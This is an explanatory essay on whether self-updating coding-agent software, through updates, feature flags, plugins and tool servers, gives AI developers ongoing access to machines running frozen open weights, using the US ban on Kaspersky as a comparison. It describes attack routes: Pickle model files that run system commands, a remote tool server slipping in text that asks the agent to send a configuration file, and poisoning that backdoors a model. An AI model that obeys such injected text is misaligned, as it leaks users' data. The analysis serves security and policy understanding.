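# Does self-updating agent software give AI developers the ongoing access that frozen model weights deny them?

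## Frozen weights, agent software and the Kaspersky precedent

The developer of a large language model can distribute it in two ways. It can keep the model on its own servers, or a cloud company's, and let customers send text to it over the network (a hosted model). Or it can publish the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, as a file that anyone can download and run. This choice largely determines who controls the model afterwards. The operator of a hosted model receives what customers send, and can change the model or close an account at any time. A developer that publishes weights can do none of this with the copies people download.

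Language models now do much of their work through software, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, that edits files and runs commands on the user's own computer. This software often updates itself, as antivirus programs do. In 2024 the US government banned the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky from the American market, in part because of what a maker can do through an update connection. There is now a similar dispute about whether an AI developer that no longer controls a model's weights can still control the user's computer through the software that runs the model.

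### What a weight file can and cannot do

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) defines weights as the numerical parameters that determine a model's behaviour by adjusting how it prioritises different parts of its input. A large model has billions of them. To produce text, a program on the user's computer loads the weights into memory and converts the user's words into numbers. It then combines the two through a long series of multiplications and additions, using the weights only as numbers to multiply by, and reads off the next fragment of text. The program repeats this calculation for each fragment.

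A model file needs to hold little besides the weights. *CryptoTensors* (2025), a paper on encrypting model files, describes the parts of Safetensors, a widely used file format from the model-sharing company Hugging Face. A Safetensors file has an optional prefix, a header in JSON (a plain-text format for structured data) and a body of raw numbers. It contains no instructions that a processor could execute, so it cannot open a network connection, and it works equally well on a machine with no network. It also has no address at which the model's maker could reach it. The maker can publish a new version under the same name, but the copy on the user's disk stays the same unless the user's software fetches the new one.

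People who disagree about whether open weights are a good thing agree that anyone who downloads a weight file can copy it, run it on their own machines and keep it forever. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, grants this while doubting that open models bring countries much independence. Özcan and colleagues see it as the danger, because a developer that discovers a serious problem after release cannot recall the model.

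James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Scientific American that users of open-weight models might not know whether the models "phone home" with their data. The programmer Simon Willison, in *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models* (Willison, 2025), quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who holds that weights alone cannot reveal anything to their creators. Lambert is right about the weights file itself. But Willison comments that because the training data is closed, nobody can conclusively rule out a model that slips backdoors into the code it writes. The developer would have to introduce that serious flaw before release. Afterwards, the developer could influence a given copy only by getting text into its input, which anyone else could also do.

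Landay's worry applies better to the code that loads the weights. Every weight file needs such code, and in some formats the file itself can contain code. Pickle, an older Python format, stores a model as instructions for rebuilding it, and those instructions can import and call functions on the computer. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a simple attack in which the file imports the function that runs operating-system commands and calls it with arguments the attacker chose. Opening the file triggers the attack. They examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found Pickle-based models in 929 of them (9.3%), including models from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. Hugging Face's scanner had rated only 21 of the suspected files "unsafe", though it had labelled almost 3,000 more "caution".

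Other releases keep the weights as pure data and ship Python code beside them, for good reason. A researcher who invents a new way for a model to keep track of word order, for example, has to publish code that specifies how the weights apply. In *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) use the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 as their example. When a user loads it with Transformers, Hugging Face's loading library, and sets an option named trust_remote_code, the library downloads the repository's Python files and runs them with full system privileges. They counted 36,697 repositories with custom code among the 2.1 million on Hugging Face, or 1.74%. In one of their attack scenarios, an intruder hijacks a maintainer's account and replaces the code in a repository that people already trust.

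The consent option has not always worked either. *Malicious Hugging Face Models Could Trigger Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2026) reported a flaw that let a malicious repository execute code even when the user had set the option to false. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, issued a separate notice that versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 of the library fetched a remote Python file and saved it to disk before checking for consent.

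In each of these cases, the outsider gains access through code. If the weights are in a data-only file and the user chooses the loading program, that route is gone and the model still works. The question about agent software is worth asking only for frozen weights loaded this way, because a user who runs a stranger's Python files has already given an outsider access.

### What a harness does

A model run in this way only produces text. It can propose a shell command, as OpenAI notes in a description of its own tools, but another program, called the harness, has to execute it. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* defines the harness as the layer around the model that provides the tools and manages the context, which is the text the model receives.

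Suppose a user asks for a fix to some failing tests. The harness combines the request with standing instructions, a description of the working folder and a list of available tools, and sends this prompt to the model. The model replies with a request to run the test suite. The harness runs the tests on the user's computer, with the user's permissions, adds the output and any error messages to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back. The model then requests a source file, and the harness supplies it. When the model proposes an edit, the harness writes it to disk and runs the tests again. The loop ends when the model's reply contains only a message to the user and no tool request. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an OpenAI engineer's account of Codex, describes essentially this cycle, and Anthropic's guide describes the same one for Claude Code.

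The harness carries out every action on the computer and determines most of what the model reads. Codex comes with instructions written for particular models, adds text about permissions, and replaces conversations that grow too long with shorter versions. Whoever controls the harness therefore controls both what goes into the model and what happens to its output. A new version of the harness can make the agent behave quite differently even if the weights stay the same.

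How much that control is worth depends on the rights the harness has. Anthropic lists the files in the project folder, files elsewhere with the user's permission, and "Any command you could run". On a programmer's machine this usually takes in:

- source code, often an employer's unpublished code;
- passwords and access keys for cloud accounts and code repositories, wherever the user's account can read them;
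- the command line, and with it the ability to install programs or delete files;
- the network, through any command that sends or fetches data.

Vendors do limit what their agents can do. Claude Code's manual mode requires the user's approval for each edit or shell command. In its automatic mode, the default for interactive terminal sessions in recent versions, a classifier reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones. Codex runs shell commands inside a sandbox, which restricts the files and network connections they can use. These limits protect the user from the model's mistakes, but they protect much less against the vendor, because the vendor's own program applies them and an update could change them. A user who wants protection from the vendor needs a barrier outside the harness, for instance running the harness on a separate machine.

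Most harnesses also accept additions. A tool server is a program that gives the agent extra functions, such as querying a company database, usually through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that the agent loads for particular tasks. A plugin packages additions like these for installation. Agent software means the harness plus all these additions. Each addition can come from a different author, and the harness's safeguards may not cover it. For example, Bolin points out that Codex does not sandbox tools from MCP servers and that these tools must enforce their own limits.

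A harness also does not need its own vendor's model. Codex can send prompts to any server that implements OpenAI's interface, including the user's own server running weights downloaded from another company. A user can therefore run one company's frozen weights with software that another company still updates.

### The case against Kaspersky

Antivirus software is a natural comparison because governments have already explained what worries them about it. In December 2017 Ciaran Martin, then head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said that an antivirus product has to be highly intrusive to find malware and has to communicate with its vendor to know what to look for (SecureWorld, 2017). Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) warned against Kaspersky's antivirus products in March 2022, shortly after Russia invaded Ukraine. ITPro's *Germany advises against using Kaspersky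 software due to hacking risk* reports that the BSI described a permanent, encrypted connection to the manufacturer's servers that customers cannot verify. In its answers to common questions, the BSI added that a Russian maker might attack customers of its own accord or under compulsion, or that hackers might compromise the maker and turn its products against customers.

The United States went further and imposed a ban. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Department of Commerce, issued its *Final Determination* (2024), Case No. ICTS-2021-002, under an executive order on the security of the country's technology supply chain. Its review began with a referral from the Justice Department in August 2021. The bureau gave three numbered grounds for the ban and included a further concern about integration under the second.

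The Department's case began with Russia's jurisdiction over Kaspersky. The company designs and develops much of its software in Russia, where the law compels companies to cooperate with the security service, the FSB. Kaspersky did not dispute this. It offered to change its US operations and staffing, but the Department rejected the offer because employees in Russia would still have had technical access to the systems.

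The Department's next ground was access to data. Antivirus software runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and can access everything on the device. The Department argued that someone could misuse this access to inspect files, and that Kaspersky could modify the software on a user's device to reroute data to servers within Russia's reach. It was also concerned about the Kaspersky Security Network, a cloud service to which participating computers send suspicious files for analysis. Kaspersky sets the indicators for what counts as suspicious, can revise them daily, and could write them to pick out sensitive material. Kaspersky replied that its staff in Russia could see only aggregated data, or data that nobody could attribute to an individual. The Department answered that this protection depended on internal policies that the company's leaders could change at will.

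Other companies build Kaspersky's code into their own products or sell it under their own brands ("white labeling"), so a customer may have it without knowing. The Department believed this made the data risk worse, because the code could end up unnoticed on networks that hold highly sensitive information.

The last numbered ground was that Kaspersky, or the Russian government through it, could use updates to install malicious tools on American devices. It could also leave chosen customers exposed by delaying or withholding new malware signatures, the patterns antivirus software uses to recognise threats. Kaspersky cited its safeguards against malicious code. The Department considered them irrelevant because, without injecting any code, the company could use its persistent access to tell hackers which devices were running which vulnerable programs.

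The argument in the published text rests entirely on what Kaspersky's products could be used to do. The text cites no case in which Kaspersky sent a customer a malicious update, although the Department's detailed reply to the company remains confidential. The Department said explicitly that the issue was whether the products "can be used strategically to cause harm", however good they might be at catching viruses. Because this argument does not depend on one company's record, it can also apply to other software.

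The remedy is revealing too. From July 20, 2024 Kaspersky could make no new agreements with Americans for the banned products. From September 29 it could no longer send signature or code updates to existing US customers, or operate its security network on their machines. The order did not tell anyone to delete an installed copy. It also exempted threat reports, training and consulting that were purely informational or educational. What it took away from existing customers was the connection, at a price to them, since antivirus software without fresh signatures recognises fewer and fewer of the threats in circulation. (The BSI's advice to German companies was to replace the product before switching it off.)

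### Which reasons carry over to frozen weights

A Chinese AI company is subject to Chinese law whether its model runs on its own servers or on a laptop in Ohio. But the government can compel the company to do only what the company is able to do, and the company has no control over a frozen copy. To influence that copy, the government would have had to intervene during training.

Integration into other products is also a concern for weights, even without a connection to the developer, and may be a greater one than for antivirus software. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party observed in a November 2026 report that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. The customer then knows as little about the component's origin as a buyer of white-labelled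 antivirus software. But the hidden model is a fixed set of numbers, with whatever flaws it had when it was downloaded, whereas Kaspersky's code had a live link to its maker.

The data and update grounds both need the connection, because deep access to a machine gives a vendor nothing unless information can get out, and a malicious update needs a way in. A vendor withholds updates by sending nothing, which works only against a product that needs regular updates, as antivirus software does. A frozen model will write code next year as well as it does now, even if newer models have overtaken it by then. Sharma argues that dependence on Chinese labs will come precisely from the next release. That may well be so, but a new release gives customers a reason to come back without changing the copy they already have.

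So the parts of the Kaspersky case that involve acting on a customer's machine after installation depend on a connection that frozen weights lack. The question is whether the software around the weights provides that connection, and if so, to whom.

"Access" can mean three different powers here, and much of the disagreement comes from confusing them. Reading data means that the vendor receives files, prompts or usage records from the user's machine, which requires outgoing traffic. Changing behaviour means that the vendor alters what installed software does, through either a new version or a remote setting that the software fetches from a server, which requires incoming data. Withdrawing service means that the vendor stops providing something the user depends on, which requires only that dependence and doesn't require the vendor to send anything.

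A vendor can have one of these powers without the others. A program that sends crash reports but never updates lets its maker read a little data and change nothing. If a user blocks every report and still accepts updates, the vendor reads nothing for now, but the next update could restart the reports or send them by another route. The Department made this point about Kaspersky rerouting data. An update can also disable the program, so the power to change a program can give a vendor the power to read data and to withdraw the program, but neither of those lets the vendor change it.

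A harness normally has less access to a computer than an antivirus program does, because it runs with the user's rights and not in the kernel. This makes it harder to hide from security software or reach another account's files, but it is less of an obstacle to stealing source code and access keys, which the user's own account can usually read. Harnesses also run commands routinely, so a harmful command from one would stand out less than the same command from a text editor.

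Whoever maintains the harness holds these powers. The developer of a hosted model already receives the prompts and can change the model or cut it off, so a harness from the same company mainly adds access to the user's files and command line. With frozen weights, the harness may be the only ongoing connection to the user. If the developer of the weights also maintains the harness, it may regain the access it gave up by releasing the weights. If another company maintains the harness, only that company gains whatever access the harness provides.

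## How a developer can change agent software after it is installed

Agent software can change after installation in at least six ways. The most obvious is for the vendor to replace the installed program. The vendor can also change settings that the program fetches from a server, update its plugins or, if the model is hosted, change how the model replies. Tool server developers can publish new versions for users' computers to download or, if they run the server themselves, change it without any download. All six routes apply to Claude Code, and Anthropic documents most of them in detail.

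### New program versions

Claude Code updates automatically when installed with Anthropic's own installer. According to Anthropic's setup guide, the program checks for new versions when it starts and periodically while it runs. It downloads and installs them in the background, and they take effect the next time the user starts the program. The guide describes no approval step. Users can run a diagnostic command to see the latest update attempt.

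Anthropic decides what to release and when, though the user can choose between two release channels. The default, "latest", delivers each version immediately. "Stable" usually runs about a week behind and skips versions with major regressions. The delay helps when other users would quickly notice a problem, such as a crash or a clumsy attack, but much less when a change is subtle or affects only a few people.

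Claude Code does not update itself by default if the user installed it through Homebrew, WinGet or a Linux package manager (apt, dnf or apk). The user has to run an upgrade command or wait for the system's regular upgrades. So whether Anthropic can put a new version on a user's computer unprompted may depend on which install command the user ran.

Qwen Code, an open-source agent from the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, also updates itself. Its configuration guide lists a setting, general.enableAutoUpdate, that checks for and installs updates at startup and is on by default. Anyone can read a new version's source code, but the default installs the update before most users would have had a chance to. An update can also rewrite the user's own settings. Older versions of Qwen Code had one option that turned off updates and another that turned off reminders about them. The new version backs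 up old settings files, converts them automatically, and turns updates off if the user had set either option. This is cautious, but it also stopped updates for users who had only turned off the reminders.

Anthropic's (2026) Claude Code changelog lists at least 20 releases between October 14 and November 10, 2026. Several of them changed how the agent behaves without changing any model. On November 6, Anthropic changed the text Claude reads after a safeguard stops a subagent (a helper agent that works on part of the task), instructing Claude to retry with a narrower prompt or inform the user instead of doing the work itself. On October 27, Anthropic switched to shorter standing instructions for any model name that Claude Code does not recognise on several cloud services. Users can read about these changes in the changelog, but two of the 20 entries mention only bug fixes and reliability improvements.

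With each release, Anthropic publishes a list of checksums, which are short values computed from files that change if the files do. Since version 2.1.89, Anthropic has signed this list with its own cryptographic key. It also signs the macOS and Windows programs individually, but not the Linux ones. Linux package managers check a signature automatically. For other installations, the setup guide gives commands for users to check manually, but does not specify whether the background updater does the same check.

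A valid signature shows that the program came from Anthropic and that nobody altered it on the way. It does not protect customers from Anthropic, which holds the signing key. The published checksums offer some protection, because a vendor that wanted to send one customer a special version would have to leave it off the public list or put it where others could see it. But the customer would notice a missing version only by comparing their copy's checksum with the list, probably after the program had already run.

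A new version gives the vendor all three powers, within the limits of the user's account. It can also affect software other than the program itself. Until November 4, 2026, for example, starting Claude Code in a code editor's terminal could install or update a separate extension in the editor.

### Settings an employer controls

Installed software can also change its behavior without a new version, because the program fetches values from a server and acts on them. Claude Code fetches both "server-managed settings", which an employer writes for its staff, and feature flags, which Anthropic sets for everyone.

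An owner of the organisation's account enters the employer's settings in Anthropic's web console. Each employee's copy of Claude Code fetches them from Anthropic's servers at startup and hourly while it runs. Most changes take effect without a restart. The settings can include permission rules, a choice of model, and hooks, which are shell commands that run automatically at set moments, such as after every file edit. If a fetch fails, Claude Code generally keeps using the last settings it received. If the computer has never fetched any, Claude Code starts without them.

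Some settings need the user's approval before they apply, and others don't. Anthropic's guide to server-managed settings describes a dialog that asks the user to approve hooks, changes to the network proxy and anything that weakens the sandbox. If the user refuses, Claude Code exits. Feature toggles and the choice of model apply without a dialog, as do standing instructions for the model since version 2.1.260. Anthropic's reason is that these instructions are text for Claude to read and Claude Code does not execute them. That is accurate, and permission checks still apply to whatever the model then does. But Claude Code turns the model's requests into commands, so text can be a fairly direct way to get commands run.

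The approval dialog cannot appear in scripts, in the VS Code chat panel or in the desktop app's Code tab, so settings apply there without approval for that run. On October 31, 2026, Anthropic announced in its changelog that settings fetched from its servers would apply without an approval prompt for Team and Enterprise logins, and that Claude Code would refuse a stored copy that fails verification. The guide still describes the dialog. If the changelog is accurate, an ordinary program update removed the prompt, and most employees no longer see these changes arrive.

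The employer chooses these settings, but Anthropic's server delivers them and Anthropic's program applies them. An employer that wants to keep Anthropic out of the delivery can put a settings file on each machine or use its own device-management system. But the server's copy ranks first, according to Anthropic's page on managed settings. By default, Claude Code uses the highest-ranked source that contains any policy and ignores most of what the others contain. A few protective settings, such as sandbox locks and lists of forbidden tool servers, apply wherever the employer puts them, and the employer can choose to merge all its sources.

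Anthropic can also require an organisation's settings to load before any session starts, which prevents an employee with an expired login from working until they sign in again. However, according to the guide, these settings are "not a security boundary", because a user on an unmanaged computer can get around them without administrator rights. They are a convenient way for an employer to set policy for cooperative staff, but they only weakly restrain anyone else.

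### Feature flags the vendor controls

A feature flag is a named value on the vendor's server that determines whether a piece of code already in the program runs. Vendors use flags to release features gradually, compare two designs and turn off something that breaks. The employer is not involved unless it blocks the program from fetching the flag values.

According to Anthropic's *Environment variables*, Claude Code loses several features when it does not fetch flags, including Remote Control (which connects another device to a session), messages between sessions on different machines and one of the tools for running Windows commands. On the Pro, Max and Team plans, it also no longer starts in automatic mode by default.

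Automatic mode, in which the classifier replaces most of the user's approvals, matters most for security. In the first session after installation, Claude Code can start in manual mode. It fetches the flags from Anthropic's server during that session, and the next session can start in automatic mode even though the program on the disk hasn't changed. So a value on Anthropic's server helps determine how much the agent does without asking, although the user can still choose the mode.

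Claude Code normally does not fetch flags when the customer reaches the model through a cloud company such as Amazon or Google. But since October 26, 2026, it has loaded model settings for those customers from a signed file on an Anthropic download server. Anthropic can change much less through this file than through flags, and the signature at least lets the program reject a file that someone other than Anthropic has altered.

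### What the March 2026 leak revealed

The source code of Claude Code leaked in March 2026, which let outsiders read how its flags worked. Their analyses vary in quality and describe a version that Anthropic has since replaced many times.

openedclaude's *Telemetry, Privacy & Operational Control* gives the most detailed account of remote control. It describes three ways Anthropic decided who got a feature. Anthropic removed some code when building the public version of the program, so users would have needed a new version to get it, and no message from a server could turn it on. Other code was present but ran only for Anthropic's employees. The rest depended on flags that Claude Code fetched while in use, which could differ by user, session or experiment. aaronmedina-dev's *Feature Flags & Hidden Commands* similarly describes flags that the program loaded at startup from GrowthBook, a feature-flag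 service.

y-agent's *Transparency & Trust* counts 757 flag names in the code that handled flags, while openedclaude mentions more than 250 flags and usage events that share one prefix. An outsider could not tell what a flag did from its name. For example, openedclaude identifies tengu_frond_boric as the switch for turning off usage reporting and tengu_amber_flint as the one for teams of agents.

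Many flags only turned a feature on or off, such as voice input, shared team memory or background memory. A flag of this kind can only switch between behaviours that the vendor has already shipped. Both are on the user's disk, where a determined person can inspect them.

Other flags carried more than a yes or no. According to openedclaude, Anthropic could, without releasing a new version, set how often Claude Code reported each type of event, from never to always, and change the size, timing and destination address of the reports. Another flag enforced program versions. For Anthropic's own employees, a flag could replace the default model and add text to the model's instructions. Flags that carry content are more powerful than yes-or-no flags because they can deliver material that nobody could have found by reading the program beforehand. If a vendor used a similar text flag for the public,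 it could rewrite an agent's standing instructions for a single user. The leak gives no evidence that Anthropic did so.

Some of openedclaude's stronger claims are doubtful, including that users had no way to opt out of telemetry (the automatic reporting of usage and performance). Anthropic's *Data usage* documents a variable, DISABLE_TELEMETRY, that turns it off, and openedclaude's own summary of the code includes a global opt-out. It would be fairer to say that users could not turn off telemetry and keep every feature, because the variable also stops flag fetching.

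The analysis also lists a remote "permissions bypass" switch that supposedly approves all tool use automatically. This looks like a misreading. Claude Code has a mode in which the user bypasses permission prompts, and the name of the file that openedclaude cites suggests a kill switch for that mode, which would bring the prompts back. The analysis also claims that Anthropic could silently move users to a cheaper model through "fast mode", but this is based on a paraphrase of the code, and Anthropic's changelog describes fast mode as an option for more speed.

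Even on the cautious reading, flags let the vendor change behaviour within the range the program allows, collect more or less usage data, and withdraw individual features. Flags are also harder to audit than new versions. Two people can run the same program with the same valid checksum and get different behaviour because their copies fetched different flag values.

### Plugins and skills from a marketplace

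A plugin can contain skills, hooks and tool servers, so an update to it can change both what the model reads and which commands the computer runs. Claude Code finds plugins through marketplaces, catalogues that list each plugin and where to fetch it. It adds Anthropic's official marketplace automatically the first time someone opens an interactive terminal session, but the user still chooses which plugins to install.

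According to Anthropic's plugin guide, automatic updating is on for most of Anthropic's own marketplaces and off for nearly all others, including the community marketplace. Shortly after a session starts, Claude Code refreshes the marketplaces that have updating on and replaces the plugin copies on disk. The running session keeps the old versions until the user runs a command to load the new ones or starts another session. The user sees a notice that gives the plugin's name and the command, but not what changed.

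Plugins can also come from the user's account on claude.ai, Anthropic's website. Each time a signed-in user starts Claude Code in a terminal, it synchronises the plugins that the user or their employer has turned on there. Employees cannot disable a plugin that their employer has marked as required.

The maintainer of a plugin marketplace, not the user, chooses whether to fix a plugin to an exact version. Anthropic's *Create and distribute a plugin marketplace* explains that the maintainer can add to a plugin's catalogue entry an exact commit (a saved state of the source code) or, for a zip file, a checksum. Claude Code won't install a zip file that doesn't match its checksum. Users can have the catalogue itself follow a named branch or tag, but they can't fix it to one commit. A checksum therefore protects users if someone tampers with the plugin's download server, but not if the maintainer,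 or an intruder in the maintainer's account, replaces both the file's address and its checksum.

One type of plugin is even harder to keep at a fixed version. Its catalogue entry contains a command that produces the plugin's files on the user's computer, and Claude Code runs that command again once per session to pick up changes. The user reads and accepts the command before installing, but the same command can later produce different files, for example if it copies them from a shared folder that a colleague edits.

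Maintainers can also withdraw plugins by marking them in the catalogue as removed. Anthropic can stop an entire third-party marketplace from loading by adding its name to a list of names reserved for Anthropic, which Claude Code checks every marketplace against. Version 2.1.205 added "healthcare" to that list and began rechecking marketplaces that users had already registered. A third-party marketplace called "healthcare" would have stopped loading until its users added it again under another name. Anthropic reserves names to keep impostors out, which seems reasonable, but an update can still switch off something that another organisation supplied.

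A plugin can include its own hooks and tool servers, so whoever controls its updates can change the agent's behaviour and read files much as the harness's vendor can. But the rest of the harness still works if the plugin is removed.

### Tool servers on the user's computer

Many tool servers are small programs that run on the user's machine. Users often set one up by giving the harness a command that downloads a package from a public registry, such as npm for JavaScript programs, and starts it. If the command asks for the "latest" version, the package's author can change what runs by publishing a new version, which the user's computer fetches the next time the harness starts the server. The harness vendor plays no part in this. The server's name stays the same, so the user may not notice the change unless a tool appears, disappears or stops working.

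A Claude Code plugin from npm can specify an exact version, such as 2.1.0, or a range, such as ^2.0.0, which accepts any later version below 3.0.0. Ranges let users receive repairs without accepting major redesigns. But they rely on the author's numbering, and an author who wanted to publish something harmful could number it 2.0.1. Packages also usually depend on other packages, each with its own author. Claude Code installs many of these along with a plugin, so the code on the user's machine can come from people the user has never heard of.

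npm compares each download with a checksum from the registry, which catches a file damaged or swapped between the registry and the user. But every new version comes with a new checksum, so a harmful version passes the check as easily as a good one. To keep the same code, the user has to specify exact versions of the package and everything it depends on.

A local tool server normally runs with the user's own rights, and, as Bolin pointed out about Codex, the harness's sandbox may not cover it. Its author can therefore obtain all three powers: the server can read the user's files and send them out, and the author can publish a new version that changes what the server does or disables it. This is close to the access the harness's vendor has, though the author might be one person maintaining a free package in their spare time.

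### Tool servers on someone else's computer

A remote tool server needs no download because all of its code runs on its operator's machines. The harness connects to the server's address, requests a list of its tools, and passes their names and descriptions to the model. When the model uses a tool, the harness sends the request to the server and adds the result to the model's input.

The server's operator can change a tool's description or its answers between requests. No file changes on the user's computer, so a checksum can't detect the change. The encrypted connection confirms that the harness has reached the right address, but it can't show whether the software there has changed. Even an employer that tests a server thoroughly before approving it might have no way to tell if it later changes.

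The operator of a remote server that looks up technical documentation could start adding a sentence to its answers, asking the agent to include the contents of a configuration file in its next query. A local server could read that file directly, but the remote operator needs the model to cooperate, and the harness's permission rules may still block the attempt. The operator can therefore change behaviour on the user's machine only indirectly. It can read data more easily, because it receives whatever the agent sends in normal use, which for a programming tool may well include pieces of source code. The operator can also withdraw the service by switching off the server.

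Since version 2.1.331 of Claude Code, tool servers can supply skills, so a server's operator can provide written instructions for whole kinds of task as well as answers to single requests. Administrators can turn this off, except for servers that users connect through claude.ai. Employers can also add remote servers for all their staff through server-managed settings, but the operator still decides what those servers do.

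### Hosted models

The vendor of a hosted model can change what the agent does without changing any software on the user's computer. It can replace the model, change the instructions it adds on the server or, in principle, treat one customer differently from the rest, and the change takes effect with the next reply. Without a copy of the weights, the user can't compute a checksum to check whether the model has changed. Any reply can also include a new command for the agent to run. In manual mode the user sees the command first and can refuse it, but in automatic mode the user may see it only after it has run.

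Operators often make visible changes of this kind. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026, it immediately moved Pro and Max subscribers who had chosen version 5.1 to the new model, although they could switch back by naming the old one. If Anthropic's safety systems flag a request, Claude Code can retry it on a different model. Anthropic also gave notice that it would withdraw fast mode for the older Opus 4.8 on November 30, after which requests for it would return an error.

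The prompts also give the operator more data than any usage report does, because they include whatever the harness has read. Claude Code's telemetry, for example, excludes code and file paths, according to Anthropic.

The model's requests still pass through the harness before they reach the computer, but in automatic mode, part of the review can also happen on Anthropic's servers. Since November 6, if a user has turned off telemetry or feature flags and the server cannot check an action, Claude Code asks the user or refuses, rather than falling back on its built-in classifier, unless the user has chosen to keep that classifier. Anthropic left this unchanged for customers of the large cloud services. One company may therefore supply both the model that proposes a command and the classifier that allows it. Such a classifier is still useful for catching the model's mistakes, but it does little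 for a customer who is worried about the company itself.

### Defaults, and what remains with frozen weights

The table gives the defaults in the 2026 documentation for Claude Code and in the May 2026 configuration guide for Qwen Code.

| Software or setting | Changes without the user acting? | When the change takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Anthropic's installer | Yes | Next start |
| Claude Code, npm | Yes, if it can write to the installation folder | Next start |
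| Claude Code, Homebrew or WinGet | No, but the user can turn it on | After an upgrade |
| Claude Code, apt, dnf or apk | No | After a system upgrade |
| Claude Code feature flags | Yes, except on most third-party clouds | Same session or the next |
| Claude Code server-managed settings | Yes, if the employer has written any | Startup, then hourly |
| Plugins from most official Anthropic marketplaces | Yes | Next session, or on reload |
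| Plugins from third-party marketplaces | No | After a manual update |
| Qwen Code | Yes | Checks and installs at startup |

If someone runs frozen weights on their own server, the developer can't change the agent through a hosted model. The other routes depend on the harness and its additions, and most of them remain open.

Claude Code, for instance, lets a user replace the address of Anthropic's model service with another. If the user sets the new address in the command-line environment, the employer's remote settings stop arriving. Program updates continue, because they depend on how the user installed the program. Telemetry to Anthropic also stays on by default with a custom address. Claude Code's web tool sends a site's name to Anthropic for a safety check before fetching a page, whichever company supplies the model. The user can turn that check off, but someone who assumes that a local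 model makes the session private might not think to look for it.

One developer makes both the Qwen weights and the Qwen Code harness. A user can download the weights, run them at home and connect Qwen Code to them through an interface that many model servers share. Qwen Code's *Terms of Service and Privacy Notice* says that, with this kind of connection, the program collects nothing beyond what the model's provider collects. When the model runs at home, the provider is the user. The notice also says that Qwen Code itself does not collect code, prompts or replies. But Qwen Code updates automatically by default, whichever model it is connected to. Although the weights stay the same, the program that runs the model's commands can be a different version each time the user opens it, and a later version could collect more than the present one.

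## The view that agent software restores the vendor's access

A self-updating harness can leave a vendor with a way into a computer that runs only frozen weights. Some people conclude that such software deserves the suspicion that governments directed at Kaspersky. In its strongest form, the argument has four premises:

1. Agent software has access to a computer comparable to that of antivirus software.
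2. Its vendor can change it after installation, whenever the vendor likes.
3. Some vendors answer to a state that is a rival of the user's own.
4. That state can compel them to use their access on its behalf.

It follows that the reasons for banning Kaspersky also apply to these vendors' agent software, even if the weights it runs are harmless.

None of the four premises is about the weights, so a government that accepts them doesn't have to settle whether any particular model contains a backdoor. This is an advantage because backdoors are hard to find. *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks* (Fedasiuk, 2026) cites research in which as few as 250 poisoned documents put a backdoor into a model with 13 billion parameters.

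### Who holds which premise

The argument has no single author. Security researchers mostly supply the premise about access, and writers on China supply the two about states.

Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra (2026), who work on security at Google, write that coding agents often have access to local files, command execution and external services. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026), a paper on securing harnesses, contrasts this access with computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's 1975 principle that a program should have no access by default and only the privileges its job requires. Coding agents routinely take on the user's own authority instead.

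The best evidence for the premise about updates is the vendors' own documentation of automatic updates, though "whenever the vendor likes" is too strong for a copy that changes only when the user upgrades it. The Bureau of Industry and Security used this premise against Kaspersky, but the writers on Chinese AI give it little attention. Fedasiuk, for example, does not discuss software updates in his article. He sees the risk of spying in the requests that users send to servers in China, and observes that most users of Chinese open weights run them locally.

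*Red Lines* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that China's ruling party tolerates no independent centres of power and treats AI as a tool of statecraft. It assesses seven leading Chinese developers. At least three of them, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), distribute agent software as well as open weights. Others may too, since CNAS reports that every major Chinese technology company launched its own version of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, within days of the agent becoming popular in China in March 2026.

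The premise about compulsion rests on China's National Intelligence Law of 2017. Fedasiuk quotes its requirement that companies "must support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work". That wording seems broad enough to cover a malicious update, but he uses it to argue that the state could obtain data the companies already hold. Requiring a company to alter software on its customers' computers is a bigger demand, and he gives no example of China doing so.

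Governments can make AI companies act quickly. According to the law firm Spencer Fane, the US government told Anthropic on June 12, 2026 that it needed a licence before sharing two of its models with any foreign national. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, which was too little time to check users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. But the order made Anthropic withdraw a service. It did not make the company send anything to users' machines.

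The premises also apply with the countries swapped, since for a Chinese company, Anthropic is the vendor that answers to a rival state. People's Daily's *Beware the 'Trojan horse' lurking in the era of AI* (2026), a Global Times editorial, followed a warning from China's national vulnerability database about backdoor flaws in Claude Code. The editorial concluded that China needs hardware and software supply chains it controls.

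### The Kimi Claw memo

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, came closest to making the whole argument in *Kimi Claw*, a 2026 memo about one product. On February 15 of that year, Moonshot, a Beijing company backed by Alibaba, announced Kimi Claw, an "always-on" agent that people operate from a browser tab. Moonshot built it by putting OpenClaw, which an Austrian developer started, into its own website. The memo covers two ways of using the agent that give Moonshot rather different access.

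Normally the agent runs on Moonshot's servers and uses Moonshot's model, so Moonshot has the same control over it as the operator of any hosted model. What the agent can access depends on what the user connects to it. OpenClaw's marketplace offers skills for services including Google Docs and the payment company Stripe.

The other way, "Bring Your Own Claw", is for people who already run OpenClaw on their own computers, where it may have broad access to files and apps. They can connect it to Moonshot's infrastructure and use Moonshot's models. Moonshot's servers then generate the requests for action, and the user's machine carries them out. Kimi's help page *Deploy OpenClaw in the cloud* tells users to install a Kimi plugin on the device that runs OpenClaw, and Kimi provides a separate command for removing it. So Moonshot has its own software on the machine even though the harness came from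 someone else.

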